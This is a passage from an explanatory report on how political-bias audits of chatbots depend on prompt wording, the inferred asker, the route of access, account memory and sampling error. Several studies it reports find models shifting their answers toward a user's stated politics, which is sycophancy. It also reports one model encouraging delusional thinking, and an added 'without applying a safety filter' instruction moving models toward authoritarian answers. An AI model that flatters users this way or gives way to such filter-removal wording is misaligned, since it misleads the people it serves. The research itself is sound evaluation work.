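Anthropic said that the Post's test did not reflect how most people use its products and that Claude generally has more space for context when it discusses politics. Google said that Gemini is designed to give balanced answers and that it could not reproduce the one-sided ones in the test. OpenAI, which replied after publication, said it could not replicate the findings and described ChatGPT as objective by default. SpaceX (which now offers Grok), DeepSeek and Gab did not reply.

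Anthropic's objection is the most specific because it gives a mechanism. A model with only 30 words may drop one side of the argument to fit. But the limit doesn't force it to, since Gemini presented both sides in 93% of its answers under the same limit, and Claude did so in 57%. The test can therefore reveal a real difference in what models leave out when space is short, though it is unclear how much that difference applies to longer conversations.

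### What happened without the 30-word limit

A replication addressed this by repeating the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and removing the restrictions in stages. It first used the Post's own system prompt, then dropped the word limit, and then the whole system prompt. Finally, it excluded questions about positions judged to be fringe. The table shows the share of left-only answers.

| Set-up | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gap in points |
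|---|---|---|---|
| The Post's test | 80.0% | 43.3% | 36.7 |
| Replication with the same prompt | about 80% | 38.0% | about 42 |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% | 45.3 |
| No system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% | 24.7 |
| No system prompt or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% | 15.8 |

The Post's prompt would lead a reader to conclude that GPT-5.5 nearly always gives only the left's side, but in the last row it usually gives both sides, and Claude always does. GPT-5.5 gave more left-only answers than Claude in every row. The Post's test is therefore much better evidence of which model is more one-sided than of how one-sided either model is.

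The replication also makes it harder to dismiss the Post's figures as a mistake, since the same prompt gave similar results. OpenAI may have failed to reproduce the figures because it used a different set-up, such as ChatGPT itself instead of the developer interface, but its statement doesn't describe the set-up.

The instructions affected the two models differently. Removing the word limit lowered GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers by about 18 points and Claude's by about 21. Removing the rest of the system prompt lowered GPT-5.5's share by another 28 points but Claude's by only 7. Part of this apparently large interaction between model and wording comes from the percentage scale, because Claude started at 38% and had less far to fall. The odds, meaning the ratio of left-only answers to all other answers, are less affected by the starting level. Between the Post's prompt and no system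 prompt, the odds fell by a factor of about 8 for GPT-5.5 and 6 for Claude, so in relative terms the two models responded fairly similarly.

Unlike the other steps in the table, the last one involved no new answers. The author reused the answers from the run without a system prompt but kept only questions that divided the parties, with at least 30% of Democrats favouring the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favouring the right-leaning one. This removed questions such as whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Few Republicans support that, so a model that argues only against it isn't clearly siding with the left.

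The published percentages are consistent with 30 questions before the filter and 19 after it, each asked five times, which gives 150 and 95 answers per model. GPT-5.5 would then have given 51 left-only answers, 36 of them to the 11 excluded questions. This means about 65% of its answers to the excluded questions were left-only, compared with 16% of its answers to the rest. All 14 of Claude's left-only answers were to excluded questions.

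The filter is reasonable, but a threshold of 20% or 40% could have kept a different set of questions and given a different figure. Party opinion also changes, so a question could fail the test one year and pass it the next. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats any proposal from a governing party, popular or not, would have reason to keep the excluded questions.

The replication has other limits. It covers only two models, which were far apart to begin with. Arya, Claude and Grok were much more likely to change order because they were all within 10 points of each other in the Post's test, but the replication didn't include Arya or Grok. It also left out Gemini. Claude's 9.3% with no system prompt is close to the 7% that Gemini scored with the Post's prompt, and it is unclear from these data which would rank as more balanced under the same conditions.

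Language models also labelled the replication's answers, whereas a reporter had labelled the Post's. The main judge was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is closely related to one of the models tested. It matched 178 of the Post's 180 labels, which suggests that it labels short answers reliably. Longer answers were harder to judge. A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with about 85% of GPT-5.6 Sol's initial labels overall and 91% in the run without a system prompt. Most of the disagreements came from the run without a word limit. Fable more often applied the label "both" to answers that mentioned right-leaning ideas but gave them little credence. These checks make it unlikely that the judges caused the fall from 80% to 34%, though the figure of 62% is less certain.

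The low figures at the bottom of the table also depend on counting only wholly one-sided answers. When the models rescored the last set of answers for any preference, 72.6% of GPT-5.5's showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 29.5% of Claude's. GPT-5.5 again came out further left, but its score on the same answers can be 16% or 73%, depending on whether partial preferences count.

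The author then tried to identify which instructions mattered most. The word limit had an obvious effect. Among the rest, the ban on titles seemed to matter more than the reading level, even though titles have little to do with politics. The author suggests this is because the instruction uses the word "essay" for the answer, and essays often argue for one side. Results from versions without that word fit this explanation, but the differences in all these comparisons were within the margin of error, so it remains a guess. If it is right, one word in a formatting instruction could bias a political test without the auditor noticing.

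### Paraphrases and changed tasks

"Sensitivity to wording" covers two different things. One is sensitivity to paraphrase, which is rewording meant to keep the meaning and the task unchanged. "Should the government raise the minimum wage?" and "Do you think the government should increase the minimum wage?" are paraphrases. A model with a stable way of answering should treat them alike, and if it doesn't, the difference is measurement error.

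A 30-word limit changes the task. Even a person with stable opinions would write something different in 30 words than in 300, and might reasonably drop the counterarguments. The fall from 80% to 34% therefore shows that GPT-5.5 behaves differently under different instructions, but not that it is erratic.

An auditor can sensibly average results over ten paraphrases of a question, because each is an imperfect attempt to ask the same thing and their errors partly cancel out. But averaging the Post's 80% with the replication's 34% gives 57%, which describes neither short answers nor unrestricted ones. It is better to publish the two figures separately and say which is closer to the use readers care about.

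It can be hard to tell whether a rewording is a paraphrase or changes the task. "Forbid" and "not allow" are logically equivalent, yet people hear a difference. "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" can refer to the same programmes, but Smith's analysis suggests that people had different things in mind. A practical test is whether a careful respondent who understood both versions could have a good reason to answer them differently. Auditors who generate paraphrases automatically need to check this, because some of the results may change the task.

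*Navigating the digital spectrum* gives a clear example of an added instruction that changes the task rather than rewording it. The study gave models the Political Compass, a questionnaire with 62 statements, and added text before some of the prompts. One such text told the model to accept the premise of each statement "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote out their answers before choosing an option, this instruction moved all 12 model variants towards the authoritarian end of the social scale, by between 0.6 and 3.1 points on a scale from −10 to +10. Agreement with a statement about racial superiority rose by an average of 1.3 steps on a four-step scale, though the researchers treat such individual questions as exploratory examples. An auditor who added this instruction to stop models from hedging would also get more authoritarian results.

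### Rigid scoring as an explanation

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) doubt that paraphrases matter much. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, they argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from scoring rules too rigid to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected form.

Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates differed in how they phrased the instructions, requested the answer and labelled the options, but the questions stayed the same. The study compared rigid scoring methods with a language model as judge. For multiple-choice questions, the rigid method took the option the model was most likely to produce as its answer, without reading any written response. For written answers, it used rules to extract the answer and compare it with the key. The judge received the question, the correct answer and the model's response,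 and decided whether the response meant the same as the correct answer.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. Rankings were also more stable with the judge. Under rigid scoring, changing the option labels from letters to numbers reversed the order of all four open models. Across all pairs of templates, the average Spearman correlation between rankings of these four models was 0.30 with rigid scoring and 0.92 with the judge.

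The improvement was smaller on other benchmarks. The table compares the same four open models under both methods and adds the three commercial ones, which only the judge could score.

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring, 4 models | Judge, 4 models | Judge, 7 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the judge raised the correlation only to 0.50 for the four models. Adding the commercial models raised it to 0.90, probably because the wider range of ability made the models easier to rank. Four similar models could still change places when the template changed, even with good scoring. Rigid scoring did as well as the judge on MATH, where its rules could recognise equivalent formulas, and both methods gave a correlation of 0.96.

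For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Overall, the model was either right every time or wrong every time on 73% of the questions. On the other 27%, at least one template changed the result, and on GPQA Diamond that share was 48%. These changes from paraphrasing mostly balanced out, so overall accuracy barely moved.

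This is a good objection to many older findings about prompts, and auditors who score answers with keyword rules should take it seriously. But it can't explain the Washington Post result, where the answers themselves had changed. A reporter read the Post's answers, and the replication used language models as judges, so neither relied on rigid matching.

The argument is also harder to apply to political questions. All six benchmarks have right answers, and the judge is given them, so it only has to decide whether two answers mean the same thing. A question about the death penalty has no answer key, so the judge has to decide what counts as support or balance. Switching from a rule to a judge may therefore create new disagreements while removing old ones. Hua and colleagues found that a different judge gave almost the same results on ARC-Challenge, but the two judges in the Post replication,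 which had no answer key, agreed less well on long answers.

### Parliamentary votes under other wordings

In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had models vote "for" or "against" motions from the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish parliaments and compared the votes with those of the parties. For the 2,701 Dutch and 10,584 Norwegian motions, they also varied the prompt. One version added detail and another reversed the order of the two options. Three others replaced the labels with "agree" and "disagree", "support" and "oppose", or "favourable" and "detrimental".

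The researchers counted how often a model changed its vote. Their basic index is

number of motions on which the vote changed / total number of motions.

A motion counts toward the index if the vote changes under any of the alternative prompts, so the index tends to rise with the number of prompts. The researchers also calculated the index separately for motions the model supported and motions it opposed, because a model that nearly always votes "for" would otherwise show most of its changes among those votes simply by having more of them.

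Small models such as Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B changed a noticeable share of their votes when the wording changed, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini rarely changed any. In both countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and progressive parties and least with conservative and far-right ones under every wording, and their estimated positions on economic and social issues were nearly unchanged.

This fits the results from people checking the answers in *Flaw or Artifact?*, where individual answers changed more than totals did. Changes have much more opportunity to cancel out across thousands of motions than across a test with 30 questions.

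However, this finding provides less evidence about rankings. The models were clustered together, mostly on the centre-left, and the pattern that held across prompts was the distance between this cluster and the parties of the right. That pattern would hold even if the models within the cluster changed places. The researchers don't report how similar the order of the models was across prompts. *BiAxisBias* did compare rankings under equivalent wordings and found them largely stable.

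The five prompts aren't all strict paraphrases. A legislator might consider a motion favourable and still vote against it because it costs too much or belongs in another bill, so prompts that use "favourable" and "detrimental" come close to changing the task. It is more impressive, then, that the overall pattern stayed stable. But the models are old, and the test accepted only one-word answers, so it didn't examine what happens when a model can explain, qualify or refuse, as today's chatbots usually can.

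### The Political Compass under 300 prompts

*Navigating the digital spectrum* varied many features of the prompt together and estimated how much each one changed the results. It tested eight open models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. Each received the Political Compass in 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format and option order, drawn from 14 languages, five versions of the instructions and four kinds of answer label. Testing every combination would have required far too many runs, so the researchers used a sampling method that covers each option evenly.

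Language was one of the strongest influences, often shifting a model's position by about 0.5 to 0.8 points on the 20-point scale. The shifts followed no simple pattern, and Slovenian and Persian could move a model as much as French or German. Instruction wording and answer format also affected the results, while putting the options before the question mattered less than language. When a disclaimer in the prompt reminded the model that this was a political test, most runs moved slightly towards the centre.

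Even so, the larger models stayed on the libertarian left on average. Gemma 3 12B, for example, had an average economic score of −2.7, too far from zero for a typical change of language to move it to the right. But a shift of that size in only one of two models with similar scores could reverse their order, so it is safer to claim which side of the centre a model is on than which of the two is further from it.

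Option order can distort scores much more. If "strongly disagree" always comes first and a model always picks the first option, whatever the statement, it scores 0 on the economic scale and +4.36 on the social scale, which is well into the authoritarian range. Identical answers cancel out on the economic scale because its statements are evenly split between those where agreement counts as left-wing and those where it counts as right-wing, but they don't cancel out on the social scale, where the split is 12 to 31.

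The researchers corrected for this by reversing the options and their labels in a balanced way and averaging the results, so a model that always picks the first option scores zero on both scales. This removes the false authoritarian score but creates a new risk for rankings, because a model that ignores the statements now scores as a perfect centrist. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, scored near the centre. Only half of its individual answers pointed towards the libertarian left, exactly what chance would give, compared with about 70% for the largest Gemma model. An auditor who ranked these models by their distance from the centre would have named Gemma 3 1B the most neutral, although its answers showed almost no sign of depending on the statements.

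In the main test, the researchers read off the probability of each answer label instead of letting the models write a response, a weakness that Hua and colleagues criticise. Some of the apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore come from this method. The researchers partly checked this with a chat version in English, in which the model first wrote a response and then chose the option that matched it. The average position in ordinary chat was 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than in the main test. However, only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two versions, and the uncertainty ranges for both differences included zero.

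The Qwen models allowed a better-supported comparison because they can answer with or without explicit reasoning first. With reasoning, their social scores varied about half as much from prompt to prompt, and their economic scores moved left by an average of 0.33 points (uncertainty range 0.18 to 0.56). The developer recommends different settings for the two modes, including output randomness, so the reasoning itself may not account for the whole difference. Two auditors who chose different modes could each get consistent results and still differ systematically by about a third of a point on economic scores.

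## Who the model thinks is asking

People's answers to a survey can depend on who asks the questions. Survey researchers call this an interviewer effect and have studied it since at least the 1940s. *Isolation, Measurement, and Control of Interviewer Effect* (NORC, 1953) compares the answers that Black Americans gave to Black and to white interviewers in 1942. The usual explanation for the effect is that people say what they think the interviewer wants to hear.

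Pollsters looked for the effect again when Barack Obama ran for president in 2008. Celinda Lake, a Democratic pollster, found that white people were 3 to 5 percent more supportive of Obama when the interviewer was Black than when the interviewer was white, according to NBC Connecticut's *Do Voters Lie About Racial Concerns*. But Gallup reviewed 26,000 interviews from September of that year and found that the interviewer's race made no difference to how Black or white respondents said they would vote. Pollsters therefore can't assume the effect is present or absent in their own surveys. Interviewers may also influence who agrees to take part, so a gap in the results doesn't prove that anyone changed their answer.

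A language model can't see who is asking, but a prompt may contain clues, such as a stated identity or a politically loaded word.

### The same questions from different askers

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether such clues affect measured political lean. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In April 2026, the researchers gave six models three sets of political questions: the Political Compass, 25 questions from the Pew Political Typology quiz, and 1,540 questions from Pew's surveys of American adults.

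They first asked every question with no introduction. Then they repeated the two questionnaires and the 500 Pew survey questions that most divided the parties, using different introductions. One read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question", and another replaced "conservative Republican" with "progressive Democrat". Others introduced the asker as a university researcher auditing AI, or as a researcher at a progressive or a conservative think tank. The questions and answer options stayed the same. The experiment produced 30,990 responses.

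For the Pew survey questions, the researchers measured how far a model's answer was from Democrats' and Republicans' answers. They used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of steps along the answer scale that one set of answers would have to move to match another. They then divided it by the largest possible move. Suppose a question has four options, ordered from left to right, and a model picks option 1. If half of Democrats chose option 1 and half chose option 2, the distance is 0.5/3, or 0.17. If all Republicans chose option 4, the distance is 3/3, or 1. On this question, the model would count as closer to Democrats.

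With no introduction, all six models leaned left on all three sets:

- On the Political Compass, they scored between −1.23 and −0.42 on a scale from −2 (left) to +2 (right).
- On the Typology quiz, they scored between −0.70 and −0.18 on a scale from −1 to +1.
- On the Pew survey questions, they were closer to Democrats on 57% to 63% of all questions, and on 70% to 77% of the 500 most divisive.

When the asker was a conservative Republican, the share of the 500 questions on which a model was closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, to between 14% and 43%. Five of the six models also moved to the right half of the Political Compass scale. GPT-4o moved right from −1.12 to −0.50 but stayed in the left half.

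The progressive introduction raised the share closer to Democrats to between 85% and 93%. The introduction from a university auditor changed it by no more than 5 points for any model, and in no consistent direction, so the models were probably not reacting simply to having an introduction.

### Accommodation, a ceiling or the model's own position

Törnberg and Schimmel calculate that the models moved eight times as far towards the Republican asker as towards the Democratic one (0.081 compared with 0.010 on the distance scale). They argue that the models already assume an unnamed asker wants a left-leaning answer, so a progressive introduction gives them little new information.

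A ceiling effect could also produce much of this asymmetry. If a model is already closer to Democrats on 75% of questions, that share can rise by at most 25 points but fall by as much as 75. Odds are less affected by this limit. At the middle of each reported range, the progressive introduction roughly triples the odds that an answer is closer to Democrats, while the conservative one divides them by about seven. The conservative introduction still has the larger effect, but by much less than eight to one.

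The distance scale is also limited because a single answer can't match a group whose members disagree. In the four-option example, a model that switches from option 2 to option 1 moves left, yet its distance from Democrats stays at 0.17. The small movement of 0.010 is also unstable. When the researchers averaged four runs, the progressive introduction brought the models no closer to Democrats on this measure, which would make the ratio meaningless. The asymmetry appeared in every model and persisted in the repeated runs, so its direction is more reliable than the ratio of eight.

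The models that leaned furthest left at the start tended to move furthest right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. Törnberg and Schimmel take this as evidence against the idea that models resist conservative cues, but they acknowledge that ceiling and floor effects would produce the same pattern. The correlation is also very uncertain because it comes from only six models, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.98.

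They tested their explanation more directly by asking the models which answer "the person asking this question wants to hear" on 30 of the most divisive questions. With no introduction, the models named the answer most typical of Democrats 75% of the time and the one most typical of Republicans 11% of the time. The Democratic figure rose to 87% for the progressive asker and fell to 19% for the conservative one.

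The result fits their explanation, but it also fits the view that the default answer is the model's own position, since a model that treats the Democratic answer as correct might assume that the asker wants the correct answer. Another result weakens the case that the models imagine a left-wing auditor. When asked to describe the unnamed asker, they mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure in 94% of descriptions, usually citing the multiple-choice format. But their average placement of this person was 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle.

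The researchers also tried three introductions with no stated politics: an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework and a retiree who had received a survey in the post. On the 30 questions, these changed the models' average distance from Democrats by between −0.01 and +0.04, compared with +0.47 for the conservative Republican. The left lean therefore doesn't depend on the models assuming that the asker is an academic.

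A conservative introduction reverses the lean in most of the models, so it would be misleading to call the lean a fixed position. The researchers accept that wording probably contributes to the reversal, since a model could treat "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative. However, the think-tank introductions, which give only an employer and a research topic, produced a weaker version of the same asymmetry. The most defensible reading is that these models lean left by default and adapt to an asker whose politics they can identify. It is unknown how much of the default comes from inferring what the asker wants.

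Newer models also adapt their answers to the user. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) put invented user biographies before questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia. Every model with enough usable answers moved towards the user's stated ideology, whether liberal or conservative. On a five-point scale, the gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and 1.48 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B. The user's race, gender, age and education had far less effect.

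### Changes in the order of the models

The models adapted to the asker by different amounts, so the choice of asker also affected their ranking. The table shows how far each model was from Democrats on the 30 questions in Törnberg and Schimmel's follow-up, with lower figures meaning closer.

| Model | No introduction | Progressive Democrat | Conservative Republican | Ordinary American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
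| GPT-5 | 0.172 | 0.186 | 0.816 | 0.315 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.216 | 0.168 | 0.748 | 0.225 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.258 | 0.173 | 0.675 | 0.324 |
| GPT-4o | 0.276 | 0.188 | 0.645 | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.297 | 0.189 | 0.804 | 0.272 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.313 | 0.222 | 0.653 | 0.307 |

Of the six models, GPT-5 is the closest to Democrats when the prompt doesn't mention the asker (first column) and the furthest from them when the asker is a conservative Republican (third column). Eleven of the 15 pairs of models change order between these columns, giving a Kendall's tau of −0.47. An auditor could therefore call GPT-5 the most left-leaning or the most right-leaning model, depending on which of the two columns they used.

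Thirty questions are too few to settle the exact order, but the larger set of 500 supports the general finding. With no introduction, the models' shares of answers closer to Democrats were within 7 points of each other. The conservative introduction lowered those shares by 28 to 62 points, so the resulting order depended mostly on how much each model adapted. These differences are repeatable. On the distance scale, GPT-5 moved away from Democrats by 0.217 in the original run and by an average of 0.228 over four runs. The corresponding figures for GPT-4o were 0.089 and 0.086.

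Even the "ordinary American" introduction moves GPT-5 from first place to fifth, though the scores in that column are close together.

An auditor's choice of words can also signal a political identity. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues asked about the same policy using terms associated with opposite sides of a debate, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". In the multiple-choice version, GPT-6 Luna changed sides in 20.9% of the pairs and Claude Haiku 5.5 in at most 0.9%, although the two had responded about equally to a stated ideology. A model's sensitivity to one clue therefore doesn't reliably predict its sensitivity to another.

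A user's identity can affect whether a model answers, much as an interviewer can affect who takes part in a survey. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of the prompts with biographies, and failed more often when the user was conservative. An auditor who dropped the missing answers would be comparing conservative users with other users on different sets of questions.

### Developer interfaces and consumer products

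Most auditors send their questions through a developer interface, or API, which lets a program query the model directly. The consumer product adds the company's own system prompt and may add safety filters, web search and information about the user. OpenAI based its objection to Convovo's voting test on this difference. Removing the system prompt, as the replication of the Washington Post test did, therefore doesn't recreate what a ChatGPT user sees.

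*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared results from the developer interface and the chat product for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The researchers sent identical questions from nine benchmarks through both within seconds of each other, with memory off and a new chat for each question. The two sets of rankings had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.52. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant 92.8% to 91.5% through the developer interface but lost 90.8% to 93.9% in the chat product. The rankings agreed least where the models' scores were close.

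Auditors can't reliably close this gap by copying the product's settings. When Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating system prompts, the average difference between the two routes fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. Those prompts may have been incomplete or out of date. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the companies ran the same model behind both routes, so part of the gap may come from differences between models.

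The route doesn't always change the order of the models. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user discuss delusions and conspiracy theories with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 over 20 turns. ChatGPT-4o encouraged such thinking more than ChatGPT-5 did through either route, but the gap was wider through the developer interface. An auditor using only the developer interface would have ranked the two models correctly but overstated the difference.

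### Accounts with memory

None of these comparisons included the memory of a real user's account. ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations when it answers a question, so it may have clues about a person's politics even if the question contains none.

The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton tested this with its 160 ChatGPT users, who lived in five states with competitive Senate races. A browser extension sent questions about candidates, the administration, voting and local election news through each user's own account, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without being told which had used memory.

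To remove chance variation, the researchers calculated the effect of memory as

average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers under the same setting.

The result was 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. With memory on, answers also moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. The change seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone.

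These effects are small, though individual answers could change much more. One Democrat in Michigan asked whom to vote for and said that protecting democracy mattered most. The answer scored 0 with memory off, but with memory on it recommended the Democratic candidate and scored −3. The project republished its findings on 18 November 2026 and still described them as preliminary, so the figures may change.

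The effect is far smaller than the one Törnberg and Schimmel found, but the two studies measure different things. A stated identity gives the model an unmistakable clue, while an account's memory may contain little about politics. Törnberg and Schimmel also required the model to choose from a list, whereas the Princeton study let ChatGPT write a full answer. The Princeton comparison may also miss some personalisation, because the model can often still access a user's name and approximate location when memory is off.

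Averages can also hide the effect of memory. If answers move left for Democrats and right by the same amount for Republicans, a balanced sample of users will have almost the same average score as accounts without memory. A ranking based on that average could be accurate even though the two groups read different answers. The Princeton audit covered only ChatGPT, so it can't show whether memory would change a ranking of several products.

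### What auditors should report about the asker

A multiple-choice format alone can lead a model to describe the asker as a researcher, so leaving out an introduction doesn't make the asker neutral. Auditors should publish everything they send with a question, including any system prompt, and say if they gave no information about the asker. They should also state whether they used the developer interface or the consumer product, which account settings were on, and when they ran the test. The dates matter because the same developer endpoint reversed its behaviour within two months in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

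An auditor who wants to describe a model's general political lean should repeat the test with at least one left-wing and one right-wing asker, and publish each model's scores separately for each asker. A single average is useful only if the auditor says which users it represents and weights the askers to match. An auditor who tests only an unnamed asker through a developer interface should say so alongside the ranking, and should not claim that it shows what conservatives, progressives or ordinary account holders will see.

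## Choosing questions and repeating them

Sampling error would still affect a model's score even if every auditor used the same instructions and described the same asker. Some of this error comes from the selection of questions, and some from variation in the model's answers from run to run. Adding questions reduces both, while repeating the same questions reduces only the error from run-to-run variation.

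### The standard error of a score

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool that the auditor could have used. The standard error is the typical distance between the test score and the score on the whole pool. It equals √(p(1 − p) / n), which is the margin of error introduced earlier divided by 1.96.

GPT-5.5's 80% on the 30 questions in the Washington Post test has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or about 7 percentage points, so its 95% margin of error is about 14 points either way. Asking more questions would shrink this margin but not any house effect.

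The 14-point margin assumes that the 30 questions represent a larger pool. For a reader who cares only about those 30 questions, selecting them adds no error, and the only error left is the variation between runs. The NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls performance on the fixed set "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the pool "generalized accuracy". An auditor who calls a model left-leaning is making a claim about the pool, so needs the wider margin.

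However, auditors usually write or pick their questions instead of drawing them at random, so the formula is reliable only to the extent that their list resembles a random draw. They also have to decide which questions belong in the pool. In the replication of the Post's test, excluding fringe questions cut GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers by more than half.

### What repeated runs add

Miller splits the variance of a score, which is the square of its standard error, into two parts. If the auditor asks n questions K times each, then

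variance of the score = (variance between questions + variance between runs / K) / n.

More runs shrink only the second term in the brackets.

Suppose the auditor asks each of the 30 questions five times. If all 150 answers were independent, the standard error would fall to 3.3 points. But a model that gives a left-only answer once will probably give one again. If the correlation between runs is r, the number of independent answers that would be equally informative is

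nK / (1 + (K − 1)r).

With a correlation of 0.8, the 150 answers are worth 150 / 4.2, or about 36 independent ones, and the standard error is 6.7 points instead of 7.3. However many times the auditor repeated the 30 questions, the answers would be worth no more than 30 / 0.8, or about 38 independent ones. It would be much better to write 30 new questions and ask all 60 once, which would lower the standard error to 5.2 points with 60 answers instead of 150.

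Repeats help more when a model is less consistent. In one of Miller's examples, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, which implies a correlation between runs of one third. Compared with one run, two runs cut the variance by a third and six runs by five ninths, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

The same reasoning applies to paraphrases and translations, which produce groups of related answers. MGSM, a test of school mathematics, has 2,500 questions, made up of 250 problems in ten versions each. For Anthropic's models, Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points when treating all the questions as independent, and 1.62 points after allowing for the groups. The 2,500 questions therefore gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones would. An auditor who writes ten paraphrases of each of 30 political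 questions likewise has 300 prompts but only 30 separate questions.

Miller advises against reducing the variation between runs by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, unless the auditor wants to study the model at that setting. Suppose a model declines every request 40% of the time. If refusing came down to a single choice between two words, switching off the randomness would make the model always pick the likelier word, and its refusal rate would drop from 40% to zero. Lowering the temperature can also make the choice of questions matter more. In Miller's example, where the model's expected scores on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, switching off the randomness triples the variance between questions because each one then scores either 0 or 1.

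### Comparing two models on the same questions

An auditor can often measure the difference between two models more precisely than either model's score. In the invented institute's test, the 10-point gap between models X and Y had a margin of about 12 points if each model received its own sample of requests. That margin is 1.96 times the standard error of the difference,

√(SE of X² + SE of Y²),

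which is about 6 points.

If both models received the same requests, Miller recommends comparing them request by request. Suppose both declined the same 18 requests, X alone declined another 12 and Y alone declined another 2. They behaved alike on the other 68, so they differed on 14% of the requests. The standard error of the 10-point gap is now

√((0.14 − 0.10²) / 100),

or 3.6 points, and the margin is about 7. The refusal rates are still 30% and 20%, but chance is no longer a likely explanation for the gap.

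This works because some requests are more likely than others to make any model refuse. An unusually sensitive set of requests raises both scores, and most of the increase cancels when the auditor subtracts one from the other. If X and Y declined unrelated requests, the margin would stay at about 12 points. Miller expects scores on the same questions to be positively correlated even for unrelated models, so the auditor can usually gain the extra precision without asking more questions.

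Readers can make this calculation only if they know how each model did on each question. If an auditor publishes only the two percentages, readers have to use the wider margin. Two auditors who used different questions can't pair their results.

### Eight models under 401 templates

*BiAxisBias* tested how much a model's social bias score depends on the prompt. The score is the share of answers in which the model picks the stereotyped option. The test used 200 statements that express stereotypes, 20 in each of ten categories such as religion, age and disability. Each statement was put into 401 templates, and eight models answered the resulting prompts, giving 641,600 responses.

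One template is a neutral baseline. The other 400 are split evenly among 20 conditions, each of which changes one feature of the baseline. Some conditions change the task, for example from agreeing or disagreeing with a statement to completing a sentence. Others attribute the statement to someone else, give the model a role such as policy maker, or set a tone such as indignation.

A separate experiment tested eight models on 200 statements, using five equivalent wordings of the question, such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Is this a statement you agree with?". In 17.1% of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement, the model changed its answer at least once across the five wordings.

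The researchers sent each model identical prompts three times for 40 of the statements to estimate how many answers would have changed without any rewording. They compared the results with those from sets of three different wordings, so that answers had equal chances to change. Rewording changed the answer in an average of 10.5% of the 320 combinations of statement and model, and identical repeats did so in 6.3%. More than half of the apparent sensitivity to wording could therefore be ordinary variation between runs, even though the researchers had set the temperature to zero.

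The 95% interval for the difference between these two rates is about 1 to 7.5 points if the 320 combinations are treated as independent, but it includes zero if the eight models are treated as a sample of models in general. The difference ranged from −8 to +15 points across the models, so at least one changed more answers under identical repeats than under rewording. The experiment is decent evidence that wording affected this group of models, but we can't use it to predict how much wording would affect another model.

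The order of the models was mostly stable across these wordings, and even the least stable wording reversed only four of the 28 pairs of models. Changing the task had a larger effect. The researchers converted the 200 statements into the styles of four existing bias tests, which they call CLEAR, BBQ, StereoSet and CrowS. In the CrowS style, the model chooses the more natural of two sentences, and in the BBQ style, it answers a question about two people in a short scenario. Nine of the 28 pairs changed order at least once across the four styles. GPT-5.4 picked the stereotyped option 7 points less often than LLaMA-3 70B in the BBQ style but 24 points more often in the CrowS style.

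Chance explains some of these reversals but not all, because for five of the nine pairs the 95% intervals lie on opposite sides of zero in at least two styles. Faulty conversions don't seem to be the cause. Reviewers found serious errors in 17 of the 200 conversions they checked, and all nine reversals remained after the researchers excluded those.

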